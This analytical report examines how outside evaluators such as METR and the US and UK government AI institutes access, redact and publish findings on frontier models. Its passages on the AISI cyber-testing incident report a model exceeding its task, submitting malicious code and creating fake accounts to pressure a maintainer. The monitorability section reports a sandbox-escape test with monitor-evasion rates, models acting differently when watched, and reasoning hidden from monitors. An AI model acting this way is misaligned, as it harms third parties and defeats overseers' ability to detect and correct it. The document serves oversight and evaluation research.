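On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave up its veto over the METR team in its offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that the company would be unable to silence the evaluators. Anthropic can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories set beforehand. According to Сизов, these include customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege, and information about the architecture of Anthropic's models. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

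These are the most generous terms in the table, but how much they let evaluators publish in practice will depend on the less obvious categories of information. Customer data is easy to recognise, and few readers need it to judge whether a model is dangerous. Information about a model's architecture is harder to separate from the evidence, because a claim about why a model behaves as it does, or how fast the next one will improve, may depend on it.

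Three weeks later, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR stated that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", an open-ended right not limited to the narrow categories in the October announcement.

The most likely explanation is that an agreement from before mid-October governed the November study, like the one by Jurkovic and colleagues. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the period of METR's work at Anthropic as 12 August to 29 October, so the study had been under way for nine weeks when Anthropic announced the new terms. Jurkovic and colleagues had also begun before the announcement, and wrote on 20 October that they expected different terms to govern future engagements.

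The agreement behind METR's November report seems to differ from the one Jurkovic and colleagues worked under. Their review mentions both a veto and a redaction right, while METR's November statement mentions only redaction. The November arrangement seems to fall between that agreement and Anthropic's October promise, with no veto but no fixed categories for redaction either. The scale of the November redactions is therefore poor evidence of how Anthropic will behave under the October promise, and it isn't evidence of a breach.

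METR had meanwhile published its own principles, dated 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. On its website, METR calls them its "approach to working with AI companies". In November, METR cited them as the basis for its right to tell readers about redactions. The principles evidently don't rule out a broad redaction right, since METR applied them to a report that Anthropic had a broad right to redact. They protect readers from being misled about how complete a report is, but don't guarantee that it will be complete.

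### What redaction statements tell readers

Some redaction statements require more trust from readers than others. Jurkovic and colleagues could state that Anthropic had removed nothing, so readers had the whole text that METR wanted to publish. The *Frontier Risk Report* has a weaker statement, in which METR says that no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions except where noted. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment of what was important.

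In its November statement, METR warned that it could share its main conclusions freely but not most of the evidence that had persuaded it. Readers therefore know that they can't check the reasoning for themselves, and can take that into account when deciding how far to trust METR.

METR found that it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out on the same day under the same redaction terms, describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Such descriptions are much more useful than black bars because they show readers which part of the argument is missing evidence.

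METR has also judged redactions that Anthropic made to its own risk reports. In October 2025, METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot report and found that the company's public reasons justified the redactions on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and this time assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

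These judgments can only cover passages that the lab wrote and then redacted, not material it left out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, had no specific redactions to assess, and METR did not review whether Anthropic had been right to omit other evidence. If a lab wrote a shorter report to avoid a dispute over redactions, the right to comment on them would be of little use unless the evaluator could also say what a fuller report should have contained.

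### What staff may say in conversation

A careless remark can reveal what a report redacts, so METR applies its six confidentiality levels to its dealings with labs, its policy work and its funding, as well as to unreleased models. Staff use a model's codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call its developer, for instance, the "playful-panda" lab. In its policy, METR also warns about calendar entries displayed on screens outside meeting rooms and about rooms with thin walls. It logs and reviews slips and near misses.

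METR staff may criticise a lab. For example, they may point out that its published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that one company's model did better than another's on METR's tests. They have to say that such comments rest on public information.

Sweeping remarks are riskier. If a researcher who has just tested several labs' unreleased models says that no lab is close to automating some task, the remark reveals something about all of them, whereas it would be a guess from someone with no special access.

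Denials are a problem for a similar reason. A journalist might ask a METR employee whether METR has access to the new models of four labs. If the employee truthfully says no for three of them and declines to comment on the fourth, the journalist can infer that METR has access to the fourth lab's model. To keep that secret, the employee has to decline to comment on all four.

This rule is sound for keeping secrets, but it also stops METR's staff from casually correcting anyone who wrongly believes that METR has checked an unreleased model. Outsiders who hear nothing about a model can't tell whether an evaluator found a problem, found none, or never saw the model.

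### What silence can mean

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose one new model in five is unsafe, and an evaluator flags 80% of the unsafe models as dangerous but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be as follows.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags the model | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Evaluator clears the model | 40 | 720 | 760 |
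| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Before any test, a reader should assume a 20% chance that a given model is unsafe. A published favourable verdict lowers that to about 5%, because only 40 of the 760 cleared models are unsafe. A lab would be glad to publish such a verdict.

If labs can veto publication and they block every unfavourable verdict, the veto achieves nothing as long as readers know that the evaluator tested all the models. The models without a published verdict are then the 240 that the evaluator flagged. Since 160 of those are unsafe, readers can infer that a model without a published verdict has a 67% chance of being unsafe, as they would have from the blocked report.

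The veto starts to work when readers don't know which models were tested. Suppose the evaluator tests a random half of the models, and nobody else knows which half. The models without a published result are now the 500 untested models, of which 100 are unsafe, and the 120 models the evaluator flagged, of which 80 are unsafe. In total, 180 of these 620 models are unsafe, or about 29%. Readers can't tell the flagged models from the untested ones, so they have little reason to treat them with more suspicion.

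If *t* is the share of models that the evaluator tests, a model with no published result has a (0.2 − 0.04*t*) / (1 − 0.76*t*) chance of being unsafe. When the evaluator tests only one model in ten, the chance is 21%, barely above readers' initial estimate of 20%, so secret testing and a veto protect a lab best when outside tests are rare.

The labs could undo the blending just by disclosing which models the evaluator had tested, without publishing any unfavourable reports. Readers could then separate the untested models, at 20%, from the tested ones without a verdict, at 67%.

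Real cases are more complicated. A lab that suspects a problem may avoid outside testing, so an untested model may be riskier than average. Evaluators also seldom deliver a verdict of safe or unsafe. And labs may withhold favourable verdicts for innocent reasons, such as a cancelled product or a trade secret in the report. If they withheld one favourable verdict in ten, a model that was known to have been tested but had no published result would have a 52% chance of being dangerous, instead of 67%. That uncertainty is unfair to labs with innocent reasons, which would benefit if evaluators were free to say that their reasons were good.

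The same reasoning applies to a single passage in a report. If a lab can remove the passage without trace, readers won't know that anything is missing. If the evaluator may say that something was removed, readers can allow for the gap, and if the evaluator may add that a conclusion depended on it, readers know which conclusion to treat with caution. These disclosures don't have to expose a secret model, because the lab and the evaluator can wait until its release to disclose that a test took place.

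Readers who know that something is missing can also ask for it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's November report. He could do so only because METR had been free to say that evidence was missing. Anthropic declined, saying that publishing the material could speed up other developers. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied on 4 December that this was no reason to refuse a committee of Parliament a confidential copy, and asked for one within a week. Under the open-ended redaction right, Anthropic decides whether to provide it.

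## What government institutes learn and release

METR's publication terms come from its contracts with the labs. The British and American government institutes also have agreements with the labs, but they are subject to secrecy and freedom of information laws as well, and they answer to politicians who can tell them to stop publishing. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the American institute to stop publishing, according to press reports.

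### Access by agreement

Neither institute has a general legal power to demand a model from a lab. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its access depends on promises that the labs began making around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. In August 2024, its American counterpart signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

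The American body has changed its name twice since then. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most of the body's public record dates from its time as CAISI.

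On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would also submit new models for testing before release. Government scientists would look for cyberattack vulnerabilities, military misuse and other threats to national security. The department then took the announcement off its website, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported. The deletion removed the official description of what the companies had agreed to, but it doesn't show that they stopped submitting models.

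Governments can offer secret knowledge, which METR can't. Checking a model's answers about nuclear weapons design requires knowing the correct ones, which the law keeps from anyone without a security clearance. The American institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS to bring in people with that knowledge from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and elsewhere. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and with defence science agencies.

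Governments can also apply pressure. The American government is a large customer, and CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI products that federal agencies might buy. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has stronger tools. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. A lab that can turn down METR with few consequences has more reason to cooperate with a department that can take its product off the market.

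### The secret framework

Ten days before that withdrawal, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It called for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

The order moved much of the work to the security agencies. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, described its main provisions in a letter to two White House officials. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director would decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers, so a lab could submit a model and never be told the results. In METR's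 engagements, the lab always learns the results, though the public may not.

A week after the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources. The apparent reason was a growing fear that advanced models could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

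The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. A first release of 132 pages in September revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

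In September the two sides agreed to narrow Protect Democracy's request to the text of the framework, the terms on which AI companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the names of the framework's "trusted partners", and the legal authority for all this. The Office of the National Cyber Director answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports. The framework was a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted in early November that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

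Keeping some of this secret is reasonable, because if the government published its cyber tests, developers could train their models on them and attackers might learn from them. Disclosing the legal authority for the framework seems much less likely to help an attacker. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell which models it covers, what happens if a lab refuses, or whether the government may publish anything it finds.

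### What the British institute publishes

The two institutes began by publishing together, with reports in late 2024 on their pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports named each model and compared it with others on biology, cyber and software tasks. They are now mostly of historical interest, but they show that a government institute can test an American lab's unreleased model and publish the scores.

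AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, and is meant to tell policymakers, industry and the public how fast AI is developing. It found that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection varies across companies. Customers would want to know which companies were behind, but a report on trends is unlikely to tell them.

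AISI publishes separate evaluations of some models. Its 2026 post on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, summarised in appsecadventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts.

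AISI also reported on its own failure, the cyber tests in which models took unauthorised actions online. It discovered in July 2026 that the tests had affected real people, and published an incident report on 4 August. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI models were involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

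AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September, after tightening controls on internet access, adding real-time monitoring and rethinking the design of the tests. The NCSC helped with these changes. For about two months, AISI's mistake reduced what the British government could learn about the most dangerous abilities of new models.

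AISI and Anthropic published follow-up studies on the same day in October and reached conflicting conclusions. Newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute over whether this was due to improved training or to the newer models noticing that they were being tested. The difference matters because good behaviour that depends on noticing a test may not continue outside one. Little is public about how much control the labs have over what AISI writes, but in this case AISI was evidently free to contradict the company whose model it had tested.

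In the December 2026 paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues asked whether monitors can still catch AI agents that do something undesirable. A monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, and can block an action before it does harm. During AISI's pre-deployment tests, the researchers tracked the properties that make monitoring possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight is becoming more critical, because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

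The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reported that the researchers also found models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether someone was monitoring them. It said OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot see the reasoning a model does silently.

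Another test examined whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% therefore measures how well the model evades the monitor once it tries, and gives little indication of how often it would try.

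The newest model in the test scored 32%. AISI calls it DERWENT and doesn't say who made it. The codename is a useful compromise because it lets AISI publish the trend without identifying the model. But a business can't use the result to decide whose agents to run on its computers.

### Chinese models in detail, American models in outline

CAISI's longest public evaluations are of Chinese models. Every model evaluation since 2025 that names its subject in NIST's publications list concerns a Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

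The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows what CAISI can do when it is free to publish. CAISI (2026) ran the model on nine benchmarks in five fields. It had committed to the overall set of tests in advance, so it couldn't choose the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which made it less likely that the model had seen the answers in training. To combine the results, CAISI used a method from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

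DeepSeek reported that V4 was roughly level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI also found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and it published the token budgets, prices and hardware it used.

Outsiders would like to see this kind of check on an American lab's system card. The V4 report includes some results for American models, because CAISI needed something to compare V4 with. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46%, against an estimated 32% for V4. But these are benchmark scores for released models, and the report doesn't cover how well the American models' safeguards held up or anything CAISI found before their release.

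UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July, six weeks after the reported halt and only a week after the model came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not name the American models it uses for comparison, but calls them "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and gives their average. The institutes tested those models with system-level safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do. The table combines the assessment's results on "The Last Ones" with those from the Mythos Preview evaluation, though the conditions may have differed between the two reports.

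| Model | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Complete attacks | Named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts | Yes |
| Most cyber-capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best | No |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 attempts | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 11 | Not stated | Yes |

The report also found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Readers can't compare this result with the American models, because the testers had turned off those models' safeguards. The public versions of the American models do have safeguards, but these tests didn't cover them.

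Part of the asymmetry has an innocent explanation, which is that anyone can run a model whose weights are public and report the results without signing an NDA. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, as Khanna (2026) quotes it, also directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish.

Still, confidentiality can't be the whole explanation. AISI publishes named results for American labs' models and compares Chinese open-weight models with closed ones, and the American institute itself published on Claude and o1 in 2024. The labs have agreed to such reports before, and OpenAI had even urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Most plausibly, CAISI could publish more about American models, at least those already on sale, if the administration let it. As a result, the public would probably not hear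 if an American lab exaggerated its safeguards, although it does hear when a Chinese lab exaggerates its model's abilities.

CAISI has continued to publish some work since the June halt, however, so reports that it has "stopped publishing" are overstated. NIST's list has since gained the Kimi K3 assessment, an item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. But CAISI does seem to have dropped propaganda and censorship from its evaluations, even those of Chinese models, although the Action Plan had called for work on that subject. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that the latest evaluations no longer covered it.

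### Trade secrets and state secrets

Members of the public can request records from a government institute but not from METR. In practice, the exemptions cover most of what they would want.

In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to AISI's parent department. Section 41 exempts information that the department received from someone else in confidence, such as a lab's account of how it trained a model. It fits AISI's own test results less well, because AISI produced them. The department could withhold those results under section 43, which covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm a company's commercial interests. It would have to show that the public interest in secrecy outweighed the public interest in release, so a requester with a good safety argument would have some chance. Section 23, which exempts information from or about the security and intelligence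 bodies, requires no such balancing. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, one of those bodies, so its involvement in a test could exempt the relevant records from release.

American law is less favourable to requesters when a company's secrets are at stake. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019, the Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that a company need not prove that disclosure would substantially harm its competitive position. Commercial information is confidential if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An unreleased model that a lab lends for testing would almost certainly qualify.

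But according to Bot Mutiny, the government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, not Exemption 4, to withhold the text of the testing framework. Those three cover classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged or deliberative documents, so the stated reason for secrecy was not a lab's trade secrets. Exemption 5 is a strange fit in one respect, because it usually protects advice that officials give before a decision, and the administration had already finalised the framework. But it also covers other privileges, and a court may accept one of them.

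Classification differs from an NDA in who can lift it. Anthropic could release METR's redacted evidence if it decided the evidence was harmless. If the NSA classified its assessment of a Claude model, Anthropic could not publish the assessment, and a tester who leaked it could go to prison.

### Who receives the findings

Labs are usually the first to benefit from an institute's findings. A British government summary, *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, says that AISI's findings help companies strengthen their safeguards. AISI's mission is also to give officials a scientific understanding of the risks, and it shares its work with the cyber and defence agencies. A finding can therefore do some good without being made public if the lab acts on it, though outsiders can't easily check whether it has.

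In the United States, more of the people who read the centre's findings now work in the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that in about April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office refused to release the framework. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

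Legislators have a weaker position. Parliament's select committees can ask for papers but in practice depend on ministers to provide them. The House of Commons as a whole can order their release but seldom does. Members of Congress have so far sent letters. In June, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", partly because its evaluations help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August, Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why the administration had blocked CAISI's reports and removed the pages about its testing agreements.

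Neither letter could compel a reply. Congress could learn much more than the public if a majority wanted to, because congressional committees can issue subpoenas and the intelligence committees can read classified material. But a member who read a classified assessment could not tell voters what was in it.

### Institutes in other countries

Several other governments have set up institutes or joined shared work, but the public evidence is mostly about cooperation on methods. In May 2026, AISI announced an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute to work on good evaluation practice and share research. A joint statement with Germany on managing the risks of advanced AI followed in June. A number of these bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which has published a list of key practices and open questions.

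Shared tools may matter as much as these agreements. CAISI ran parts of its DeepSeek evaluation with Inspect, a free testing toolkit from AISI, and AISI released more of its software in June 2026. An institute without access to unreleased models can use such tools on public ones to check whether another government's numbers are believable.

### Government institutes and nonprofits

Government testers probably have the advantage on weapons and cyberattacks, because they can draw on classified expertise and get models without safeguards. METR has examined the companies more closely. It has interviewed staff, read internal risk assessments and put its own people in Anthropic's offices, whereas the institutes' published work is mostly about how models behave.

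Access to company records can reveal problems that no test of a model would. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. Gathering material for METR in August led Anthropic to notice that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

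Governments can publish quickly. The Kimi K3 assessment came out within a week of the model's release, and AISI disclosed its own incident within weeks at most. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* took longer, appearing in May and covering work from February and March, but assessing four companies takes much more time than running one set of cyber tests.

METR publishes more useful detail than either institute because it routinely states the terms it works under. Readers of its November report know that Anthropic removed most of the important evidence. When CAISI publishes nothing about an American model, readers have no comparable information. A list of the released models CAISI has tested would help, even without results.

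Government institutes are most vulnerable to political change, and the American one has suffered far more from it. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost his job running CAISI after four days in April 2026. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic for his removal. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and in November the centre still had only an acting director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

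Some critics told the Associated Press that White House control might lead officials to alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring it more money and influence. Both could happen. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but the halt in June already muted some, and a larger budget alone would not restore them.

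AISI has been more stable than CAISI, but its publications have no more legal protection than CAISI's had, and a future minister could give it the same instruction. No official can order METR to stop publishing work based on public information, though a lab can stop giving it access.

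## What confidential reviews have made public

The case for giving outsiders confidential access to a lab depends largely on what the public learns as a result. Anthropic's risk reports are a good example because METR has reviewed them several times and published its objections. Readers can sometimes compare the company's original text with the version it wrote after a review.

| Review | What Anthropic argued | METR's verdict | Change to Anthropic's report |
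|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose a very low risk of sabotage | Agreed | Anthropic revised passages about its training and addressed many other points |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 poses a very low risk of sabotage | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | A revised draft met eight of METR's objections |
| May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate | METR expected Anthropic to correct a survey result |
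| 20 October 2026 | Risk from misaligned models was low as of July 2026 | Agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Unclear |

### An answer that turned out to be wrong

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage to be very low but not negligible. One of their main supporting claims was that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If that is true, people who read its chain of thought have a good chance of catching it planning complex sabotage.

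As with GPT-5, METR needed to know whether training had pushed the model to make its reasoning look innocent. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that METR sent Anthropic a similar assurance checklist. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that it might not have been. Anthropic then revised parts of the risk report, and later published information about how it had dealt with the problem in three of its models.

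Anthropic seems to have believed its first answer and would probably have published a risk report based on it, so METR did more than pass on what the lab already knew.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check those answers against what staff believed. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. The method is good because people who haven't seen the official answer can't simply repeat it. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it managed only one interview before it published, so this is weak evidence that the answers matched what staff believed.

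METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything down, although METR thought this unlikely in such a limited model. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the original issues in its own text.

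The public can read METR's checklist but not Anthropic's answers. Anthropic also withheld its estimate of how much more effective compute it had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Effective compute is the computing power needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of methods. METR considered the estimate important to its assessment and couldn't verify it directly, but agreed that Anthropic should redact it.

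During the review, METR received permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4. Separate NDAs can evidently prevent two evaluators from sharing findings about the same model unless the lab agrees.

### Before and after criticism

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, has two versions. One assesses the draft METR received on 11 February, and the other assesses a revision Anthropic sent on 3 March after reading METR's comments. METR (2026) recommended the February version to readers because it assesses the report as METR first received it.

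Anthropic had argued in February that dangerous goals would most likely come from reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR objected that such goals could also arise earlier, when a model learns from large amounts of text or learns to imitate examples. After the revision, METR dropped this objection. It also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. In total, the revision removed two significant objections and six minor ones.

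METR's most important remaining doubt was about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often the model noticed this or how its behaviour changed when it did.

The review made public some of what Anthropic had told METR in private. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, and METR disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of the unscanned ones, which largely reassured METR.

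The review also disclosed methodological problems in a published test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which is reassuring, but the problems led METR to suspect that other experiments in the report had undetected problems too.

METR assessed how much Anthropic had removed in the five redacted passages, whether its stated reasons were right, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. METR mostly approved of the redactions, but it would have described one as protecting operational security as well as public safety, and it thought Anthropic could release some of another passage with little downside. The redacted text had not greatly influenced METR's conclusions.

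Readers may have missed more from the private correspondence, which METR did not assess in this way. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that the older model's good behaviour was reassuring about the newer one. After learning how the two models differed in scale and training, METR thought the differences were plausibly too large to support that argument. Anthropic's review of the text led METR to reword one point to reveal less about those differences, so outsiders don't know how large they were.

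METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been publicly available for weeks without a major incident. Observing this did not require confidential access, and evaluators cannot have such evidence before a model is released.

### The sixteen-person survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also covered the danger that a model could automate scientific research, including AI research. Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for the results to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

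For its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR was able to see the questions in Anthropic's staff survey. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have picked the same answer as one who put it at 1%, so even if everyone had picked it, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low. Staff were told at the start that the survey was a main input into ruling the company's danger threshold in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have hinted at the expected answer.

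Five of the 16 had at first given more worrying answers. Three thought it likely that the model could replace a researcher within the three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic sent direct messages to those five, but not to the other 11, to clarify what they meant. In its March review, METR wrote that all five then changed their answers. By May, METR had learned that one of them had never directly answered the question, so only 15 of the 16 had put the chance below 50%.

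METR had repeated Anthropic's mistake in March, despite asking the company many questions. It found the error only after looking into the follow-up conversations, which it saw only in summary.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the argument in the company's published risk report did not support it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report to go on. It agreed because its own tests, and months of public use without credible reports of automated research, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough.

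METR shared its objections in March and April, then wrote an updated review assuming Anthropic would correct the miscounted answer. That correction would fix one sentence but leave the choice of answers, the framing and the small sample as weak as before. Anthropic also showed METR examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes and results from its monitoring of the pace of research. METR said the information Anthropic shared made the risk look lower, but the public can't examine most of it.

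### Low risk because the models are limited

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) made a more elaborate argument about misalignment. It claimed, for instance, that the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. It focused on Mythos 5 and a system it called only "Model 2".

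Jurkovic and colleagues agreed on 20 October that the risk was probably low, but mainly for the first of these reasons. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

This kind of agreement is more worrying than it sounds. Good safeguards might still work on the next model, but that model will probably be more capable, which would weaken the main reason for METR's agreement. A favourable verdict on these grounds shouldn't carry over to the next model without new evidence.

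The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Private evidence made METR more worried in October, after making it less worried in May. Although the public doesn't know what the examples were, knowing that they counted against Anthropic helps anyone deciding how far to trust the published case.

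The review was relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, whereas METR's November review of another section used extensive private data. It is unclear whether Anthropic changed anything in response.

### Four companies in one report

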